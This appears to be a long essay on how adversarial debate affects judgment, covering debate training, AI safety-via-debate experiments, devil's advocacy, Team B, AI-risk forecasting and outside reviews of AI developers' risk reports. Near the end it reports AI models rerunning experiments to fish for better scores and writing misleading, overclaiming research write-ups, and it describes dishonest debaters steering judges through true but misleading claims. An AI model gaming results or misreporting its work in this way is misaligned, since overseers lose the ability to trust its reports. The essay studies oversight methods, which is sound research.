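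One argument against debate training is that tournaments penalize doubt. A debater who changes her mind halfway through a speech will lose, and one who admits that she does not know a figure gives her opponents something to attack. The training may therefore produce people who can build a good case for anything, including their own mistakes. Practice in finding objections could also strengthen bias, as knowledge seems to do when people judge political arguments.

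Self-persuasion is more direct evidence on this side, since it appeared within 15 minutes and mostly lasted until the next day. Still, a shift of a few points towards a randomly chosen side may do little lasting harm to a debater who argues the opposite side of a similar question a month later. The shifts might even cancel out over a season, but they don't for a politician or lobbyist who argues the same side for years.

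These findings do not establish whether joining a debating society improves a student's judgment. In a convincing test, researchers would offer places by lottery and later ask both lottery winners and losers to judge unfamiliar questions with known answers. They would need to measure accuracy and calibration as well as argument quality, since the training is bound to improve students' arguments.

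Adjudicating may be a more useful exercise than debating. An adjudicator has to follow both cases, keep her own opinion out of the decision and explain to the losers why they lost. The adjudicators answered factual questions better than the debaters did, which fits this idea, although they may have been more knowledgeable or experienced to start with.

Some organisers have changed the speakers' task instead. In *Anti-Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy*, Boeree describes a debate about government regulation of AI that began in the usual way. The two speakers then had to make the best case for each other's view, attack their own arguments and look for a solution that combined the two views. Boeree calls the format experimental. Asking speakers to attack their own arguments removes their main reason for hiding weaknesses. Schwardmann and colleagues caution that their own results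 come from an extremely competitive setting and may not apply where people are trying to reach agreement.

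## Debates with a known answer before human judges

AI researchers who stage debates hope that the side with the correct answer will usually win, whereas tournament organisers look for motions that either side can win.

Researchers are interested in these debates because of how companies train AI models. In one common method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Barnes and colleagues compare this to paying a physicist according to how good their answers look to a layperson, which would reward lazy and incorrect answers. The problem gets worse as models come to know more than the people rating them. If a layperson can pick out the honest side when two experts disagree, developers could reward models for winning debates instead. The experiments test this with stand-ins for these more knowledgeable models, either human experts or AI models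 with information that the judge lacks.

### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI had people debate problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. One problem asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and the bubble weighs almost nothing. The debaters understood the problems well, while the judges found them confusing.

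The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In the early debates, people could write whatever they liked, and the results were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges took about an hour.

One reason was that dishonest debaters could evade questions. In a debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and replied with a new question. Judges struggled to track which questions still needed an answer.

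The team then made debaters commit to specific claims and limited each round to one disputed claim. But debaters had only 250 characters for each argument, and the concepts were new to the judge, so a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous claim and later say they had meant something else.

Dishonest debaters also gained by controlling how the judge thought about the problem. They could break it down in a misleading way, then make claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters who focused on attacking this breakdown seemed to do worse than those who presented a case of their own. So the team had both sides present their cases at the same time and then attack each other's.

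Its remedy for ambiguity was the cross-examination of copies described earlier. A debater picks one of the opponent's past statements and questions a copy of the opponent taken when the statement was written, before anyone knew which meaning would be convenient. The debater can ask the same question about ten times and quote whichever answer is most useful. The judge reads only the quoted exchange, so the questioning takes little of the judge's time.

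Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed to help in practice. The next obstacle they met was the obfuscated argument.

### Stories that the judge cannot read

Later researchers mostly replaced physics with reading comprehension. Two debaters read a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words. The judge does not see the story, only a question about it, two possible answers and what the debaters write. Debaters can quote from the story, and the software marks exact quotations as genuine. Because the story is fiction, judges can rarely guess the answer from what they already know.

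The questions come from a collection called QuALITY. Most people who had only 45 seconds with the story got them wrong, but people with unlimited time got them right.

Alicia Parrish and co-authors (2022) found that neither one-turn debates, in which nobody can reply to a false claim, nor two-turn debates helped people answer questions from this collection.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let the judge decide when to end the debate. Their 19 participants, 12 of them members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and could continue for a small deduction from her score. The researchers also ran consultancies, in which a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. The adviser could write and quote twice as much per round as each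 debater, so that judges in both conditions could receive the same amount of text.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Before hearing any arguments, they nearly always rated the two answers about equally likely. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

The ten-point difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the calculation treats every session as independent, even though the same judges and stories appeared in multiple sessions. The consultancies also began months after the first debates and involved some different participants. The researchers' main result held up under partial checks for these problems.

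The judges' mistakes help explain what an opponent contributes. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked important evidence, and in a quarter of these cases the judge had stopped after one round.

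When GPT-4 replaced the human advocates, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance. When GPT-4 argued alone, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time if it defended the right one. When human advisers argued alone for the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time. An opponent had little to add in the GPT-4 debates because judges could already usually tell when GPT-4 was lying.

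#### More persuasive models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI advocates that argued better. Each model drafted each argument 16 times, and another model picked the draft most likely to convince a judge. The human judges were 21 people selected from 30 for the quality of their explanations and their agreement with one another. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

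The judges' accuracy rose from about 60% to 88%, so replies here weakened false cases more than true ones. If two equally persuasive advocates had cancelled each other out, as they might have if the single AI persuader in the quiz had faced an opponent, accuracy would have stayed near 60%.

Khan and colleagues then tested AI judges with models that varied in persuasiveness. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debater with the right answer improved more than the one with the wrong answer. But when a single consultant argued with no opponent, greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate.

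Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. This surprised the researchers, because asking questions lets a judge steer the debate towards whatever she is unsure about. The debaters may already have covered the points that mattered, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

#### What the hidden text does

These two experiments nearly meet the conditions of Milgrom and Roberts's model, in which advocates can hide evidence but not forge it. Both debaters can read the full story, and neither can fake a quotation. An adviser working alone can leave out the sentence that settles the question, but in a debate the opponent also has that sentence and has a reason to show it to the judge.

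Khan and colleagues warn that their results apply only where debaters can supply evidence the judge can trust. Without genuine quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge who had not read the original could not tell.

Ordinary disputes seldom meet these conditions so fully. A historian can quote a document, but the judge may not know whether it is typical of the archive. In the experiments, all the evidence is in one short story, so the opponent can check a quotation's context within minutes.

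### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 and climate change as subjects. People already have opinions about these, as they don't about the plot of an unfamiliar story. The results below are for the COVID-19 claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks.

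The researchers recruited 34 people whose views on the pandemic matched the scientific consensus and 34 who were sceptical of it. Participants said whether a claim was true, discussed it over three rounds with either one copy of GPT-4o or two copies arguing opposite sides, and then answered again. The models had reference material they could cite. Each format had 448 sessions.

| Judges' views | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
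|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, the improvement was greatest for people with mainstream beliefs, at 15.2 points. That figure is the difference between their accuracy after a debate and after a consultancy, and about half of it comes from consultancy making them less accurate. Debate itself raised accuracy by seven points in both groups.

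It is unclear why consultancy harmed the mainstream group and not the sceptics. In a statistical model that accounted for repeated answers from the same person, the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

People with mainstream views went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Sceptics changed their answers in a similar pattern under both procedures.

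The consultancy figures also show that a judge can respond more to true arguments than to false ones and still gain nothing. Participants switched 75% of the time when they were wrong and the adviser was right, and 51% of the time when they were right and the adviser was wrong. But participants were initially right more often than wrong, so advisers had more chances to mislead them than to correct them. Among these disagreements, advisers corrected about 62 answers and changed about 71 from right to wrong.

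Debate also improved calibration. The researchers measured it with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge who always reported 50% confidence would have scored 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debates and considerably worse after consultancies.

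### Unfamiliar technology without a hidden text

Carro and colleagues looked for questions on which people hold weak beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten technologies and scientific developments, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and the printing of human organs. Their five experiments with people included 507 participants, who each saw only one debate or consultancy. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words. The debaters had no hidden text to quote, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up.

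The table gives the results for people who judged alone and answered the same question before and after.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 80 | 92 |
| Right before | 41 (51.3%) | 38 (41.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 16 | 19 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 18 | 4 |
| Right after | 39 (48.8%) | 53 (57.6%) |
| Average confidence before and after | 57%, then 73% | 58%, then 68% |

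The rise after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028, after correcting for the number of tests). Consultancy changed more minds, but about equally in both directions, and it raised people's confidence more than debate did.

Judges in the debate condition started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, largely because of the experiment's design. The researchers balanced the sample so that about half the participants held a false general belief, such as that nobody had developed a reliable supersonic aircraft, and wrote each false statement to fit that belief. Of the 45 people in this condition who held a false general belief, only 9 began with the right specific answer.

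A group that starts below 50% accuracy can improve just by becoming unsure. If 23 judges chosen at random had changed their answers, accuracy would have risen to about 46%, because more judges were wrong than right at the start. But random changes would have had only about a 1% chance of producing a split as uneven as 19 changes to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one, so the debates probably did more than make judges unsure.

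Debate undid much of the harm from a misleading belief, but judges still did little better than guessing. Their 53 right answers out of 92 are not reliably better than chance. Among people who began with the false general belief, 44% were right at the end.

Debate's advantage over consultancy is also less certain than the two results suggest. Final accuracy was 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy, a gap that could be due to chance. The change in accuracy differed by about 19 points, which is more than chance would usually produce, but the consultancy group started ten points higher and so had less room to improve.

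The rule that kept each debater to one line of reasoning may have made lying harder than usual. In a debate about US policy, one copy of Claude pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976, and the other had to keep arguing that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner. Without the rule, the dishonest copy could have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only what the policy was. Barnes and colleagues' dishonest debaters had exploited this freedom to reinterpret.

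In a separate condition, 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, about the same rate as people who answered the question under debate. Carro and colleagues take this to suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. It may, but the result was not reliably better than guessing (uncertainty range 49% to 67%).

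Confidence after a debate was a useful guide to whether people were right. Of those who had read a debate about the question they were answering, including some who then discussed it with others, 61% were right. Among the 28% who were at least 85% confident, 75% were right. An organisation could therefore accept confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking, though it would have to check most verdicts.

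### Voting and discussion among judges

Carro and colleagues also simulated group verdicts. They took answers they had already collected, formed 72 artificial groups of three people who had read the same debate, and counted each group's majority answer as its verdict. In a second version, they gave more weight to the answers of more confident people.

| | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
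|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| People who discussed with each other | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People who discussed with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The 19-point gain under voting was the largest in the study, but part of it comes from the arithmetic of majorities. The members of these groups gained about 13 points as individuals. If three independent judges go from being right 45% of the time to 58%, their majority goes from about 43% to 62%. Voting amplifies the judges' lean in either direction, so it lowered accuracy before the debate and raised it afterward. For someone who wants a correct verdict, voting after the debate adds about four points, from 58% to 62%.

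Weighting votes by confidence improved accuracy less than the percentages suggest. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in 47 groups and the simple majority was right in 45. The earlier jury example showed that larger groups would not necessarily do better.

In the discussion experiment, 127 people read a debate, answered, and then talked it over in small groups by text chat for three to ten minutes. Discussion led six people to change from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. Average confidence still rose from 66% to 71%.

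Discussion helped students with the Linda puzzle far more than it helped people who had read a debate about fusion, probably because a student who had solved the puzzle could show the others why the answer was right. The people who had read the debate all knew the same arguments, and someone with the right answer had no way to prove it to the rest.

After discussing the debate, people were right 62.2% of the time, almost the same as majority votes. Carro and colleagues rank voting above discussion because it produced larger gains, but the stronger argument for voting is that it takes fewer resources and does not make people more confident without reason.

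The paper's abstract also reports that incorrect positions may be more persuasive than correct ones when judges deliberate, but this result comes from AI judges, not people. The researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 true or false general beliefs and had them discuss debates in panels. In panels of three, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. When the panels mixed different models, minority judges gave up correct answers less often than wrong ones (19% versus 26%). The people who talked to each other switched from correct to wrong answers about as often as from wrong to correct.

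### When an opponent helps

Set side by side, the experiments show a similar gap between debate and consultancy at very different levels of accuracy.

| Experiment | Evidence the judge saw | Accuracy without arguments | One advocate | Two opposed advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advocates | Genuine quotations | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Genuine quotations | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
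| Khan and colleagues | Genuine quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Cited sources | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Arguments only | 41% to 51% | 49% | 58% |

Judges did best where they could trust the quotations. That fits the theory, but the studies also differed in other ways. Khan and colleagues' judges had weeks of practice, and many of Michael and colleagues' judges were competitive debaters who learned the right answer after every session. Carro and colleagues' judges were online workers who read a single short debate. An experiment that gave the same judges the same debates with and without genuine quotations would test whether the quotations made the difference.

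Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps judges most when it gives them information they lack, and less when it has to overturn a belief they already hold. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that when no text was hidden from AI judges, debate did not consistently beat asking them directly.

Debate also helps only when a single advocate is good enough at deceiving judges for an opponent to matter. This explains the only comparison in which debate had no advantage, which used GPT-4 in 2023. Newer models are far more persuasive, so we can infer little about them from that result.

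Consultancy is a deliberately harsh comparison, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. In Rahman and colleagues' data, people were right 84% of the time after talking to an adviser who argued for the truth and 37% of the time after talking to one who argued for a falsehood. If people responded the same way however reliable the adviser was overall, an adviser who told the truth more than about 70% of the time would have led them to the right answer more often than a debate. Debate is therefore most useful to someone who has no good reason to trust a single adviser, which is the situation AI researchers have in mind.

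None of the experiments shows how judges would do against the best possible liar. Khan and colleagues used models whose training inclines them towards honesty. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their human debaters may have missed dishonest strategies that would have won, or given up too easily, which would make debate look safer than it is. Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI had planned to find a format that worked reliably and then try to make it fail, using harder questions, outside testers and cash rewards for anyone who could make the wrong side win.

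## Arguments over plans, including plans for AI

OpenAI's team knew which side was wrong, so it could plan to reward people for making that side win. A committee choosing between two plans doesn't know which is better, and it may never find out.

Suppose a town can afford either to build a flood wall or to move 200 houses to higher ground. After hearing both cases, the council builds the wall. If the chance of a serious flood is 1% in any year, there is an 82% chance of none in the next 20 years. Until one comes, a sound wall and a useless one look the same. The wall's value also depends on future choices, such as whether later councils pay for its upkeep. Even if a flood breaks through, the town won't learn how many families would have refused to move.

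Sometimes the argument changes the outcome. If engineers persuade a dam's owner that the dam will burst, the owner repairs it, the dam holds, and the engineers appear to have been wrong.

Researchers who study planning therefore use substitutes for the right answer, such as experts' ratings of a plan or forecasts that can be checked within a few years.

### Appointing an opponent

Business researchers have tested two ways of building opposition into a planning meeting. In *devil's advocacy*, one person or subgroup attacks the plan. In *dialectical inquiry*, the opponents also present a rival plan based on contrary assumptions. If a company's plan to expand into Brazil assumes that demand there will grow, a devil's advocate lists reasons to doubt that growth. Under dialectical inquiry, the opponents assume that demand will stay flat, propose a plan for that case, and debate the two plans.

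David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus, in which group members discussed a business problem freely until they agreed. Groups that used either form of opposition produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more eager to work together again, which matters if the same people have to carry out the plan.

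Opposition also seems to help groups make better use of their members' abilities. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using either technique did reliably better than the average of their members, while consensus groups did not.

Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments in 1990 and found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry beat relying on unchallenged expert advice. Which technique is better remains unclear. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a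 loosely defined planning task. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result, but the groups using it took longer.

In planning tasks like these, a "better" plan is one that raters judged better on paper. Nobody tested the plans by opening the factory or launching the product. A group told to question its assumptions will probably write more of them down, and a rater will notice. That may well improve the plan, but the raters, much like tournament adjudicators, could tell which case was better argued but not which was right.

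### Dissent that people mean

A devil's advocate is assigned to criticize and may not believe the criticism, and the rest of the group knows this. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned position, one whose real opinion contradicted it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. Groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the devil's advocates.

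The first of those devil's advocates believed what she was arguing, and the group knew it, yet announcing that she was playing a role apparently weakened her effect. In an earlier experiment by Nemeth's group, people who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for what they already believed. One plausible reason is that a role-player will not hold out against the group, so nobody has to answer her.

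Nemeth writes in *How to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) that organisations like devil's advocacy because they want the stimulation of dissent without the conflict and dislike it brings.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt and co-workers tested whether disagreement helps groups find the right solution. They had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates in a hidden profile task, which has a known best answer. Groups whose members all started out preferring the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups whose members disagreed found it more often, even when all of them had started out wrong, mainly because they discussed the candidates more thoroughly. Groups in which somebody already favoured the best candidate found it most often.

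Disagreement is associated with worse results outside the laboratory than in it. De Dreu and Weingart pooled studies of teams and found that those with more disagreement about their work tended to perform worse. Disagreement may have harmed these teams, or teams whose work was going badly may have had more to disagree about.

### Team B

In 1976 the CIA held a contest of this kind over its estimates of Soviet forces. Critics believed the agency was playing down the threat and wanted outsiders to study the same secret evidence. According to a Los Angeles Times (1993) article, one CIA director refused in 1975, but the next, George H. W. Bush, agreed in an election year when President Ford faced a challenge from the right of his party. Two of the three outside panels studied air defence and missile accuracy. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims and is usually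 what people mean by "Team B".

Both sides agree that Pipes's panel argued better than the CIA's analysts. In her history *Killing Détente* (1998), Anne Hessing Cahn quotes an official who compared the meeting between the eminent panel and the much younger analysts to a professional football team playing a high school team. Pipes recalled that one analyst sat speechless after a single question.

Team B concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. Cahn found many of Team B's specific claims badly exaggerated. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. It also found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that the Soviet navy might already have deployed one unnoticed, so no observation could count against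 its claim.

Team B's defenders have a better case on method than on numbers. Pipes argued that the CIA counted weapons and assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The CIA's declassified memo *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* supports much of this criticism. It agrees that the agencies did too little to understand Soviet motives, but it calls the charge that intelligence consistently underestimated Soviet aims "far too simplistic" and notes a lack of documentation. The agency's retrospective *Watching the Bear* also says that analysts more often assumed Soviet intentions than stated them. NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025), an introduction to extracts from Team B's report, argues that some of the faults the team identified persist in American intelligence.

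A claim about what Soviet leaders wanted is much harder to settle than a count of bombers, which can eventually be checked. Paul Warnke, an arms-control official quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, thought outsiders might usefully check estimates of weapons but not of aims. The Senate Intelligence Committee examined the Team B affair and declined to say which team had been right.

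The agencies' estimates were also challenged from only one side. The CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), which contains Team B's report, explains that the organisers deliberately chose members who took a gloomier view than the agencies did. A CIA review in 1989 found that the agencies' major estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. If so, the analysts were already too pessimistic, and Team B pushed them in the same direction. A panel of optimists, which nobody convened, might have corrected the error.

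### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

Disputes about the dangers of AI also depend on events that may be decades away. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on short-term questions. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

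Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates were supposed to converge but didn't. At the end of the tournament, the typical AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the typical superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Perhaps they hadn't talked for long enough, or about the right things. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and had them spend about eight weeks in 2023 reading, arguing and looking for the source of their disagreement. The typical expert spent 31 hours on this and the typical superforecaster 80. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the outcome. The table shows each group's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a similarly drastic and permanent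 loss.

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's estimate fell by five percentage points, while the sceptics' rose by only a fiftieth of a point. Their odds changed by similar proportions, with the concerned group's falling by a quarter and the sceptics' rising by a fifth. Most of the gap remained on either measure. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end.

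Participants on both sides also looked for questions that would be answered within seven years, by 2030, and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap between the two sides by only about one point.

Nobody in these discussions could show the others that a probability was right. Each side found the other's arguments familiar, and the researchers traced much of the disagreement to general outlooks, such as views on how readily the world changes and how much proof an unprecedented claim needs. Part of the disagreement was about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. For a broader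 set of bad outcomes over that period, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

### How the early forecasts fared

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group gave to the AI progress that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
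|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more. If these were four independent tests, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they are closer to one test repeated, because all four results depend on the same rapid improvement in language models.

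Across all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as energy and nuclear weapons, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts were even more over-optimistic than the superforecasters about green hydrogen and removing carbon dioxide from the air. People's short-term accuracy also had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought the coming century would be. Someone who correctly expects AI to improve quickly may still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone, so the benchmark results settle only part of the argument.

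Later forecasts varied in accuracy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that survey respondents' median forecast was 40% for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, they expected 62% and the result was 82%.

Forecasts by AI companies are especially hard to judge. The companies profit from optimism, which is a sensible reason to discount their predictions, but their staff may also know more about what is coming.

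### A public vote on AI risk

In Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), held in Toronto on 22 June, the audience voted on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Support for the motion fell from 67% to 64%, so LeCun and Mitchell won under the usual scoring, which is based on the shift in votes.

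The organisers, Munk Debates (2023), report that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. That is the net change, and more people may have switched in both directions. If each side had persuaded 9% of those who began against it, the motion would have lost six supporters per hundred audience members and gained three, which matches the reported result. The vote is therefore compatible with two equally persuasive teams, and it does not measure the size of the risk.

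### Written cases that a system is safe

Engineers often have to argue for a plan in writing to a regulator or senior manager. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writers usually know from the start what conclusion they have to reach. The engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that this invites confirmation bias, because people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She recommends asking them instead to show how it could be unsafe.

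The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had treated the work as paperwork, left about 40% of the hazards open and missed the one that probably destroyed the aircraft. Investigators read a safety case most closely after a crash, so equally careless cases may exist for aircraft that have never caught fire. One accident also can't show how often the bias leads to a wrong conclusion.

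AI companies now publish similar documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents part of its argument as numbered claims. One is that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, which roughly means pursuing aims the developer did not intend across many situations. The report gives four arguments for this claim, including experience with earlier models and the company's own tests. Each argument alone supports only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

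The combined strength of four moderate reassurances depends on whether they could all fail together. Suppose each method would miss a misaligned model 30% of the time. All four will miss it less than 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 30% of the time if a model that gets past one method gets past them all. Shared errors limit the benefit of a larger jury in the same way.

#### What an outside reviewer can add

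Outside reviewers can act as the opponent that a safety case otherwise lacks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In May 2026 it examined the company's February argument that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. It objected, among other things, that surveys like the one in the report seldom produce calibrated answers, and that AI could speed up research substantially long before it automated all of it. A reader who judged the report by its argument might therefore have rejected a conclusion that METR thought was right.

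In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version that METR saw gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

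The public wording was technically consistent with 1.97, but few readers would have guessed the figure was so close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) found that the report understated the acceleration. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

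Most of METR's team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased them towards finding it.

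Readers cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, an opponent who has the damaging document shows it to the judge, but METR could show the public only some of the documents it had.

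Other reviews have had less evidence to examine. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a reviewer who sees only the developer's own document can test its reasoning and little else, and may never learn of a failed test that the document omits.

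### Reports written by AI

AI systems increasingly write up research themselves, which gives judges more arguments to check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) tested two leading models. Each had to invent an AI training method as good as one it had never seen, which human researchers had recently published. Each could use 3,000 hours of processing on specialised chips.

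OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, but both write-ups implied success.

The models had rerun nearly identical experiments and kept the best scores. Suppose a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the method's true level, which will look like progress to anyone who doesn't know about the other nine. The models' working notes show that they understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left its reruns out. Both models also described their methods as new when they had borrowed from existing work.

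Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue. Dishonest debaters in OpenAI's physics experiments had similarly led judges to a wrong answer through a series of true claims. The researchers caught the models because they had the experimental records and knew how well the human method performed, information that a manager reading only the write-ups would have lacked.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a study of papers written by AI agents, warns against trusting an automated reviewer alone. It found three types of failure when reviewers examined the artifacts behind each paper as well as the paper itself.

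These findings concern particular models. Newer models did better on Epoch AI's task, but they had probably already been exposed to the published method. The top scorer, GPT-6 Astra, partly rebuilt that method without attribution.

### Choosing between alignment proposals

People who fund or direct AI safety research have to choose between proposals for *alignment*, getting AI systems to do what people intend. A direct test of their judgement would be to have them rank a set of proposals, then carry out all of them and see which worked. Telling which worked is especially difficult. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", although benchmarks can measure particular failures, such as deception.

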